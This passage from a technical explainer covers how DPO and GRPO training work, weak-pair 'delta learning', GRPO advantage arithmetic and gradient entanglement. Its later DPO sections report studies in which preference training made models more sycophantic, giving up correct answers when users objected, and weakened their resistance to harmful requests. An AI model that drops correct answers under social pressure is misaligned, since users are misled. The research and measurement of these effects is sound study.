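The run in which the good and bad answers both had three headings is the most direct evidence that DPO doesn't copy a feature they share. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the number of headings the model wrote towards three, while DPO on these pairs left it about the same.

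When the preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two, the average rose to 81 headings. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the model puts almost every word in bold. This is a success by their chosen measure, but the text is useless. The pairs showed that more headings are better but included no example of too many, and the loss always favours a larger margin.

To test general quality, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the preferred answers and those of a 3B model from the same family as the rejected ones. The preferred answers were therefore no better than what the 8B model already wrote. The 8B model's average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3 with DPO, but fell to 62.7 with SFT on its own answers and to 63.2 with the pairs reversed. These differences are small, but they are in the directions the hypothesis predicts.

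### Comparison with Tülu 3

The largest experiment used the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented 8B model. Its developers collected answers from strong models, had GPT-4o score them, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts but had one small model write every preferred answer and an even smaller one write every rejected answer. They used no judge because they assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The averages below cover 11 benchmarks. GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics.

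| Training pairs | Writer of preferred answers: average | GSM8K | Student after DPO: average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | – | 57.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 59.3 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 75.7 | 61.1 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.4 | 83.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | various, mostly stronger | – | 63.0 | 84.2 |

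The best weak pairs scored 0.4 points higher than the original data. That difference is too small to mean much, especially since Geng and colleagues chose the best of five random seeds, and the Tülu 3 developers had also chosen among seeds. The recipe gave a similar result on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with the weak pairs and 54.8 with its own preference data.

A model with a weak average score can still be strong on particular benchmarks. All three models that wrote the preferred answers scored higher than the student on the competition problems in MATH, and Qwen 2.5 3B scored twice as high, at 63.1 against 31.2. The student's improvement on MATH could therefore come partly from learning from models that are better at math. This explanation is less likely for GSM8K with the Qwen 1.5B pairs, where the student gained 3.8 points even though the writer of the preferred answers scored almost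 10 points below it.

### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues also built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score a sample of the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The student's performance rose with the average gap in score between preferred and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off.

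The quality of the preferred answers mattered up to a threshold. Answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains than the size of the gap would predict. Once the preferred answers came from a model about as good as the student, better ones added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the student, and stronger models helped more. DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model produced larger gains than SFT on answers from the 72B model, but the student had already been through SFT on strong data, so further SFT may have had less to add.

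Two datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the preferred answers, and the 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that this happened because training lowered the probability of rejected answers that were much better than the student's own. This is the reverse of the flawed pair in the four-answer example, because here even the rejected answer has qualities the student lacks.

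### A proof for logistic regression

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their result for a much simpler learner. Each input x is a vector of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and its correct label is 1 if θ* · x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, for some unknown vector θ*. A student with weights θ assigns probability σ(θ · x) to label 1. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*, falling from 100% at 0° to 50% at 90°.

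Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label every input. The stronger teacher's label y_c is the preferred one and the weaker teacher's label y_r is the rejected one. The student maximises log p(y_c | x) − log p(y_r | x), which is DPO without the reference model or the weight. The gradient for one input is:

(y_c − σ(θ · x)) · x − (y_r − σ(θ · x)) · x = (y_c − y_r) · x

The gradient is zero when the teachers agree, whether they are both right or both wrong, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. The stronger teacher is right on most of those inputs. Averaged over all inputs, the update points along θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖, the difference between the teachers' directions.

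Training improves the student with high probability if:

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · N > 0

Here α_c, α_r and α₀ are the cosines of the angles that the teachers and the student make with θ*. The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. N measures how closely the difference between the teachers aligns with the direction of the student's own errors. The theorem also requires a large enough d, a batch size proportional to d, a small learning rate and a limited number of steps. The condition does not require either teacher to be better than the student.

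If the teachers' errors point in random directions, N approaches zero as d grows, so most pairs of teachers meet the condition. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of pairs meet it once d exceeds 2,000.

However, the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. When d is very large and all the errors are unrelated, the student in this example can reach only about 80.2% accuracy. If training continues too long, the student ends up pointing along the difference between the teachers, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, lower than either teacher's.

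The difference between the teachers is more accurate when they share errors. If both err in the same direction, the weaker one further than the stronger, most of the error cancels. The difference is then 85% accurate, although the teachers are still right only 70% and 60% of the time. Models from the same family probably share many errors, which may be one reason why pairing them works better than we would expect from the random case. The theorem doesn't directly cover shared errors, and a language model is far more complicated than a linear classifier.

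### Later tests

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a prominent use of the idea. The developers first tried to improve their older preference data by using better models to write the answers, and found no gain. Pairs built to have a clear difference in quality worked better. The 7B model's preference data combined 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one with 125,000 pairs chosen by a GPT judge, because the two kinds improved different benchmarks. Since Qwen3-32B is much larger than the student, this result supports training on differences in quality but doesn't test whether the preferred answers can be weak.

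Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested weak answers on the reasoning model Nemotron-8B in *Decomposing the Delta*. SFT on solutions from s1-7B, a weaker reasoner, made Nemotron-8B worse at mathematics. Training it with DPO to prefer those solutions to ones from s1-3B improved it about as much as DPO on pairs of right and wrong solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1.

They then tested how much of the benefit came from correct final answers. They took solutions to the same 3,500 problems from a single 4B model and trained on all four combinations of right and wrong for the preferred and rejected solutions. The student started at about 71.1% on mathematics and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case. Preferring right solutions to wrong ones worked best, but even preferring wrong solutions to right ones gave a small gain.

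Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. They support this by showing that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in how well each step followed from the last worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. But it isn't obvious why a model's wrong solutions should be better reasoned than its right ones. The gain from reversed pairs may instead mean that DPO on reasoning traces has some benefit whichever trace is preferred.

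The method can also fail within a single family of models. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on pairs that preferred a 7B search agent's answers to a 3B agent's lowered its score by 1.3 points on a test of multi-step questions. The paper suggests that the two agents had trained on tasks of different difficulty and improved in different ways, so their answers differed in more than quality.

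### Differences that no one meant to teach

A pair has to differ in quality to be useful, but it will usually differ in other ways as well, and DPO can amplify those too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for the risk when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p_c of the preferred answers and p_r of the rejected ones, a guesser who sees only that feature can identify the preferred answer with accuracy:

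½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

For example, if the model that writes the preferred answers uses bullet points in 80% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses them in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. Drawing both kinds of answer from a varied pool of models can, because the model that uses bullet points more often will sometimes write the rejected answer.

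In real data, answers from Qwen3-4B were longer than those from Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. Answers from two OLMo 2 models showed almost no difference in length, but style could still distinguish them. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on answers to grade-school mathematics problems, using features such as bold text and hash marks but not length. It ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another.

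They then trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on such pairs. Its average score on four benchmarks fell by 0.14 points across the different pairs of models, whereas training on answers written by many models and ranked by a judge raised it by 4.80 points. Averaged over several student models, those trained on data from a single pair of models learned to separate preferred from rejected answers far more accurately than those trained on the judged data, but improved less on benchmarks. This would be expected if they had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of how good it was.

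These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' success with Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Both teams used length-normalised DPO, so that doesn't explain the conflict. The studies differed in the models they trained, the models that wrote the answers, and the benchmarks. Geng and colleagues also reported their best pair of models, while Curci and colleagues averaged over several. In the weak pairs for Tülu 3, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a preference for longer answers can't account for that success.

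Curci and colleagues didn't remove the stylistic features to see whether performance recovered, so their evidence for the cause is indirect. Using nine models as writers, without a judge, raised the average score for three of four students, but the results stayed well below those with judged data. The biggest gains were on IFEval, one of the tests Curci and colleagues had used to rank the writers, so better ranking could explain some of the improvement they attribute to variety.

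Using a judge to label the pairs doesn't remove the problem, since judges have biases too. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a drift towards excessively long answers as particularly pronounced in DPO. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best pairs, the student trained on the new labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the student trained on labels based on model size. In *Olmo 3*, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, before filtering, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs labelled by model size.

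Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that training on the OLMo 3 pairs also made models more sycophantic. Developers can measure length and formatting, but this trait hardly shows in the text. The researchers asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object, for example with "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The sycophancy rate, the share of answers that the model then changed to a wrong one, was 12% for the 7B OLMo 3 model after SFT and 32% after DPO.

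Most of the increase came from pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. Qwen3-32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed lowered it to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other contrastive objectives, including SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO did.

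Blank and colleagues also trained 15 students on pairs of outputs from different teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. How much a student changed therefore depended on the difference between its teachers, as expected from the loss, and not only on how sycophantic the preferred teacher was.

Almost none of the training text shows the behaviour. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of these, and the model does not abandon a right answer under pressure in any of the 11. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy made little difference. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. But those experiments used SFT and found only weak transfer between unrelated models, whereas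 here the trait passed from Qwen teachers to an OLMo student and to Tülu 3, which is based on Llama.

Safety training may be vulnerable in the same way. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with an average resistance score of 57.6 against 71.1. When Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer the 3B model's answers over the 1.5B model's, the Tülu model's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They suggest that the difference in resistance between the two Qwen models caused the drop. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the Llama pairs also lowered the score, to 82.0, even though the preferred answers came from the more resistant model. Training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so some of the drop probably comes from the prompts that all these datasets share.

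## Scoring outputs against others in the same group

When the good and bad answers in a DPO dataset come from different models, training also teaches other differences between those models. GRPO avoids this because it samples every answer in a comparison from the model being trained. It also doesn't require anyone to choose pairs, because a checking program or a reward model scores each answer.

### One update, step by step

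*DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source reinforcement learning system, sets out the standard algorithm before changing parts of it. For each prompt, the trainer:

1. takes a snapshot of the current model, π_old, and samples G rollouts y₁…y_G from it;
2. gives each rollout a reward rᵢ, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one;
3. computes the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / sd, using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards;
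4. computes for each token the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability under the snapshot;
5. adjusts the parameters to increase the following objective, sometimes several times before sampling again.

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · KL

The clip function replaces a ratio outside its limits with the nearest limit. The last term penalises distance from the reference model, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

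Suppose the model answers 17 × 6 eight times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If seven of the eight are right, each right one gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the larger push. If a share p of the group is right, the two values are:

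A⁺ = √((1 − p) / p)  A⁻ = −√(p / (1 − p))

*DAPO* gives wrong answers a reward of −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference.

At the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Later, with the usual ε of 0.2, a token in a right answer stops contributing to the gradient once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the snapshot, and a token in a wrong answer stops once it is less than 0.8 times as likely. *DAPO* points out that the upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens. A token that starts at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token that starts at 90% can never reach it because the limit would be 108%.

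### Why features common to the whole group cancel

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the advantages in a group do too: 2.65 − 7 × 0.38 is zero apart from rounding. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, treat this as the property that shapes the whole gradient. Let gᵢ be the gradient of log π(yᵢ) and ḡ the group's average gradient. If all tokens have equal weight and there is no KL penalty, the first update is:

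(1/G) Σ Aᵢ gᵢ = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ) = Cov(r, g) / sd(r)

The first equality holds because subtracting the same vector from every gradient has no effect when the advantages sum to zero. The result is the within-group covariance between reward and gradient. Training increases a parameter only if the rollouts whose gradients push it up more tended to score higher. Any part of the gradient that is identical in every rollout cancels.

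The table shows one step for the four answers to 17 × 6, starting from equal probabilities with a learning rate of 1. Answers A and B are tidy, and A and C are correct.

| Rollouts in the group | Change in weights (tidy, correct) | Correct answers after | Tidy answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | (0, +0.5) | 62% | 50% |
| A, B, C, D | (0, +0.5) | 62% | 50% |
| A, A, D, D | (+0.5, +0.5) | 62% | 62% |
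| C, C, B, B | (−0.5, +0.5) | 62% | 38% |
| B, B, D, D | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |

In the group A, A, B, B, every rollout is tidy, so training neither encourages nor discourages tidiness. The same is true in A, B, C, D, where tidiness varies but is unrelated to the reward. In A, A, D, D, the right answers are also the tidy ones, so training reinforces both correctness and tidiness, as DPO does when A is preferred to D.

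DPO trains on the same confounded pair in every pass over the dataset. Under GRPO, this model is as likely to produce C, C, B, B as A, A, D, D, so chance links between tidiness and reward cancel over many groups. They also shrink as groups grow. When half the answers are right, the chance push on tidiness has a standard deviation of 0.25 with four rollouts and 0.125 with 16, while the push toward correctness stays at +0.5. But if the model's right answers really are tidier than its wrong ones, GRPO reinforces tidiness however many answers are sampled, because tidiness then predicts reward.

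### Openings that only some rollouts share

Every token in a rollout has the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment, because when a rollout succeeds through one good step, training reinforces its preamble and filler as strongly as that step. That is true of a single rollout, but the same preamble may also appear in rollouts that failed.

Suppose four of the eight answers to 17 × 6 begin "17 × 6 = 60 + 42", including the only correct one. That opening gets +2.65 from the correct answer and −0.38 from each of the three wrong ones, for a total of +1.51. The openings of the other four answers, all wrong, get a total of −1.51. An opening shared by all eight would get a total of zero.

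*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a general version of this. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution, whether or not it also scores the final answer. The paper shows that GRPO has the same objective as a method that scores each shared opening by the average reward of the rollouts containing it. In the example, that average is 0.25, compared with 0.125 for the whole group, which gives an advantage of 0.38. The opening counts four times because four rollouts contain it. The proof assumes equal weights for all tokens and one update per batch.

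GRPO can therefore distinguish a promising opening from a poor one without step labels, but only up to the point where a rollout diverges from all the others. After that, a good step and the mistake that follows it get the same coefficient.

Sullivan and Koller checked how often rollouts share an opening by training a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts had no shared opening, but this is weak evidence on its own because a single common first word would count. The proportion of tokens inside shared openings is more informative, and it rose sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off.

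They also found that training can make the opening of the best answer less likely. Suppose three of six rollouts share an opening and earn rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. Rollouts with that opening average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely even though the best answer starts with it. The effect is stronger because the loss counts the opening three times, once for each rollout. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of rollouts that share the token and everything before it, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

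In a toy test, GPT-2 had to choose left or right four times. One path earned 1, the other paths with the same first turn earned −1, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. Late in training, GRPO never produced the best path, while λ-GRPO produced it 75% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the DeepSeek model averaged 55.8% on five mathematics benchmarks with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO. With the penalty, it averaged 57.4% with λ-GRPO and 53.9% with GRPO. A small Llama model scored 1.6 points higher with λ-GRPO than with GRPO without the penalty, and 0.2 points lower with it. The margins of error are wide, around nine points for the DeepSeek model on AIME 2024.

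### What spoils the cancellation

The standard objective averages over each rollout's own tokens first, so tokens in shorter answers count for more, as in length-normalised DPO. Suppose all eight rollouts share an opening, and the one correct rollout has 100 tokens while the seven wrong ones have 200 each. Each token in the opening gets 2.65/100 from the correct rollout and −2.65/200 from the wrong ones together, a net push of about +0.013. If the lengths are reversed, the push is about −0.013.

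*DAPO* drops this averaging for another reason. Overlong rollouts often contain gibberish and repetition, and dividing by their length leaves only a tiny penalty on each bad token. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives every token the same weight and restores the cancellation for openings. The cancellation doesn't extend to a habit that recurs throughout the text, because longer rollouts contain more instances of it. If the wrong answers are longer, the habit can get a net push downwards.

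Clipping also affects the update once the ratios have moved away from 1, though its effect on shared text is fairly benign. An opening common to all eight rollouts has the same ratio in each. If the opening has become more than 20% more likely since the snapshot, clipping removes the correct rollout's upward push but keeps the downward pushes from the wrong ones, because those would bring the ratio back towards 1. If it has become more than 20% less likely, only the upward push remains. It follows from the formula that in both cases the update moves the opening back towards its earlier probability.

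The KL penalty applies to every token regardless of the reward, so it doesn't cancel. It keeps shared behaviors close to the reference model's, and it preserves bad ones as strongly as useful ones. DAPO drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

If every rollout in a group shares a property, that property's contributions to the update cancel only to the extent that its gradients match across rollouts, as in a DPO pair. This is true even with equal weights, no clipping and no penalty.

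DAPO makes three other changes. It raises the upper clipping limit to 1.28 so that the probability of unlikely tokens can increase more, because with the usual limit the rollouts in some groups soon became nearly identical. It treats answers that run past the length limit less harshly. It also discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. Qwen2.5-32B reached 30% on AIME 2024 when trained with plain GRPO and 50% with the full method. When the developers added the changes one at a time, equal token weights raised the score by one point, the higher clipping limit by two, the two changes for overlong answers by nine together, and discarding uniform groups by eight. The gain from each change might have been different if they had been added in another order.

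Another 2025 variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation and redistributes the loss among tokens, according to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026). Without the division, the lone correct answer in eight gets +0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. These still sum to zero, so the cancellation is unaffected, but the relative weight of each prompt changes. The total push on right answers is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and to p(1 − p) without it. A prompt with one right answer in eight therefore gets 66% of the push of an evenly split prompt with the division, and 44% without it.

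### Groups in which every rollout scores the same

If all eight rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Such groups become more common as a model improves, and *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct rollouts kept rising during training. *DAPO* discards both kinds of group and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

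The problem is more serious when the responses in a group are all bad. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that a group of equally unsafe responses produces no gradient from the reward, so only the KL penalty affects the update. In that study, GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts, and the researchers had to enlarge the set to 1,000. Each of the 30 prompts came up about 80 times, so its rollouts may soon have begun to score alike. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation, but they didn't measure how many groups had equal rewards.

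A defect can also survive in groups with mixed rewards. Suppose a group contains C, C, D and D, which are all jumbled. The update is (0, +0.5), so the model becomes more accurate but stays just as jumbled. Adding a penalty for untidiness to the reward wouldn't help, because every rollout would lose the same number of points and the subtraction would cancel the penalty.

Training starts to remove the defect only when the model samples an output without it. If 1% of the model's outputs lack the defect, a group of eight has an 8% chance of containing at least one such output, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. If that output scores higher than the rest, training reinforces it strongly. A lone success in a group of G outputs gets the largest possible advantage, √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight and 7.9 for a group of 64.

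### A bias in the advantages

The group's mean reward is an estimate of how well the model does on the prompt. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (January 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues argued that this estimate is systematically off in the groups that produce an update. The estimate is correct on average across all groups, but groups with equal rewards produce no update, and in the rest it tends towards 50%.

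Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time. A group of eight answers that contains both right and wrong ones has a mean of at least 12.5%, because at least one answer is right. Measured against the true rate, a correct answer's advantage before division should be 0.95, but measured against the group mean it is at most 0.875. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, correct answers get too little credit when the true rate is below one half, and wrong answers get too small a penalty when it is above one half. For groups of two to eight and success rates spread evenly, the estimated advantage is too low in more than 63% of cases when the rate is below one half, in more than 78% when it is below a quarter, and always when it is below an eighth. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. At a 5% success rate, a correct answer's normalised advantage should be 4.36, but in a group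 of eight it is at most 2.65.

Their remedy, history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting, tracks the model's accuracy across batches and uses it to give harder prompts more weight. They report improvements on five mathematics benchmarks when they add it to GRPO and its variants.

The practical importance of the bias is less clear than the title suggests. On a hard prompt, the inflated mean gives right answers too little credit and also penalises wrong ones too much. Averaged over all groups, with uniform groups counted as zero, the update with only the mean subtracted equals the true policy gradient multiplied by (G − 1)/G. For eight rollouts this factor is 7/8 at any difficulty, which is no worse than a slightly lower learning rate. This calculation applies to the first step on fresh samples and weights all tokens equally. Yang and colleagues state that their result concerns only mixed groups.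 If their method improves models, it may be because extra weight on hard prompts is useful, not because the method corrects an error in the average update.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's gradient has a simple form. If m rollouts are right and n are wrong, the first update is:

(√(mn) / G) · (average gradient of right rollouts − average gradient of wrong rollouts)

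The difference between the two averages equals the average difference over every pair of a right and a wrong rollout. With one right answer among eight, there are seven such pairs, and the difference is multiplied by 0.33. Each pair's contribution points in the same direction as a DPO update. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) uses this to prove that, with binary rewards and no clipping, GRPO and DPO differ only in the positive weights they give to pairs. A wrong rollout that closely resembles a right one can therefore lower the right one's probability, as the rejected answer can in DPO.

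In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) use the same connection to argue that the benefit of a group comes mostly from the contrast between its rollouts, rather than from the better estimate of average reward that developers usually cite to justify large groups. Two rollouts from the same model on the same prompt have a lot in common, so their gradients are positively correlated, and subtracting one from the other removes noise that both contain. With the best coefficient on the wrong rollout, a correlation of 0.8 would cut the variance by 64%. On this view, the cancellation that spares shared features also makes training more stable.

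If that is right, groups of two should be enough. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 when the rewards differ and zero otherwise. Wu and colleagues compared groups of two and 16 on several models. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, after training on MATH problems.

| Model | MATH-500: before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 | AIME 2025: before | Groups of 2 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
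| Qwen-1.5B | 31.8 | 69.3 | 70.2 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 47.2 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| DS-1.5B | 65.1 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 27.0 |

Across all the mathematics tests, training with groups of two achieved 98.1% of the performance of training with groups of 16, using an eighth of the rollouts and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% figure compares final scores, which include what the models could do before training. DS-1.5B, the strongest model before training, improved on AIME only a little over half as much with groups of two as with groups of 16.

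Wu and colleagues also argue that training with small groups doesn't neglect hard problems, because eight groups of two have about the same chance of including a correct answer as one group of 16. This is true when the number of rollouts is equal, but their main experiment gave the small groups an eighth as many.

GRPO can learn from a contrast between just two rollouts, but other results suggest that group size still matters. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that 7-billion-parameter models learned more from the same number of problems with groups of 32 than with groups of 4, 8 or 16. Small groups were better when computing power was scarce, and large ones when it was plentiful. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training fluctuated more with groups of two, and attributed this to computing a mean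 and standard deviation from so few samples.

### Where the likeness ends

DPO and GRPO differ not only in where their pairs come from but also in when the training signal weakens. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the margin between the two outputs grows. GRPO gives all right rollouts in a group one coefficient and all wrong rollouts another, however large the margin between them already is. Its signal weakens only when the model stops producing wrong answers and they no longer appear in the sample.

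*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* notes that DPO and GRPO also score different quantities. DPO uses the log-probability of a whole output relative to the reference model, while GRPO uses an average of clipped token ratios relative to the latest snapshot. GRPO's average can improve without making the right answer more likely than the wrong one. For instance, if a right answer's probability rises from one in a million to 1.2 in a million while a wrong answer's stays at one in a thousand, GRPO's score gap widens, but the wrong answer is still far more likely.

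The paper proposes a method called ConSPO that makes GRPO more like a contrastive loss in both respects. It scores a rollout by its average log-probability per token, s(y), and compares each right rollout with all the wrong ones in its group. For a right rollout y⁺, it maximises:

τ · log [ exp(s(y⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(y⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(yⱼ⁻)/τ)) ]

The fraction inside the logarithm, P, is the right rollout's share of a softmax over the rollouts. The right rollout's coefficient in the gradient is 1 − P, which shrinks as its share grows. Each wrong rollout's coefficient is minus its own share, so the most probable wrong answers get the largest penalty. The coefficients still sum to zero. ConSPO also requires right rollouts to score higher than wrong ones by a small margin, which grows early in training.

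The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 47.2 | 49.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 29.8 | 31.9 | 34.0 |

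ConSPO scores highest on all four models, beating GRPO by 2.4 to 4.4 points, while DAPO and Dr. GRPO do better than GRPO on some models and worse on others. Each score is the method's best from its regular evaluations, which inflates all of them. On the 1.5B model, ConSPO's average fell to 42.7 after reverting to GRPO's plain difference between right and wrong scores, and to 43.4 after reverting to clipped ratios.

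ConSPO's gains may come more from the extra weight it gives hard prompts than from adapting its penalties to the model's current scores, which is the explanation offered. The experiments set τ to 10, which makes the softmax almost flat. If one wrong answer's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than another's, which is a large gap, its penalty is only 5% larger. ConSPO therefore mainly changes how much each prompt counts. In a group of eight, the total push on right answers is about 0.88 when one is right and 0.50 when seven are, whereas in GRPO it is 0.33 in both cases. This favours hard prompts, as history-aware weighting does. The paper's comparisons don't include a run of GRPO with the same prompt weights, which would help to settle the matter.

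## When good and bad outputs are too alike

In DPO and GRPO, the training effects of features shared by good and bad outputs cancel only as far as their gradients match, and what remains can make the good output less likely. Two papers from October 2024 explain how this happens, one using the gradients of the two outputs and the other using the model's internal vectors.

### Gradient entanglement

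Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the good and the bad output. A DPO step moves the parameters by C · (g⁺ − g⁻), where C combines the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. For a small step, each output's log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

Δ log π(y⁺) ≈ C · (‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩)

Δ log π(y⁻) ≈ C · (⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²)

The change in the good output's probability therefore depends on the bad output's gradient, and vice versa. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) call this gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*.

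Suppose C is 1, the squared norms are 1 for the good output and 4 for the bad one, and the inner product is 1.5. The good output's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the bad output's by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The margin grows by 2, so the DPO loss falls, but both outputs become less likely.

The good output loses probability only if the bad output's gradient is longer than its own and points in a similar direction. If the two gradients had the same length, their inner product could never exceed the squared norm of the good output's gradient. In the example, the bad output's gradient is twice as long, so the good output loses probability whenever the cosine of the angle between the gradients is above 0.5 (here it is 0.75). Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected output's gradient was the longer one.

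Swapping the two norms gives changes of +2.5 and +0.5, so both outputs become more likely. That is a problem in safety training, where the rejected output may be one the model should never write.

The shared text after an error is a likely source of the trouble. Yuan and colleagues analyse two answers that differ in a single token, assuming that the model finds the shared tokens after it more likely in the good answer. In the good answer, training leaves the probability of the opening unchanged, raises that of the distinguishing token, and lowers that of every shared token after it. Take two answers to 17 × 6 that differ only in giving 102 or 112, and suppose the model gives these numbers probabilities of 30% and 50%. For a small step, the log-probability of 102 rises by 1.2 times the step size. Suppose each later token behaves like the full stop in the earlier example, with a probability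 of 90% after 102 and 60% after 112. The log-probability of each such token after 102 then falls by 0.06 times the step size. With more than 20 of them, the correct answer as a whole becomes less likely, even though 102 itself becomes more likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. DPO raised the log-probability of the correct answer when the two answers were just "Positive." and "Negative." It lowered that log-probability when both answers continued with "sentiment", and lowered it further when they continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

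### Answers with the opposite meaning

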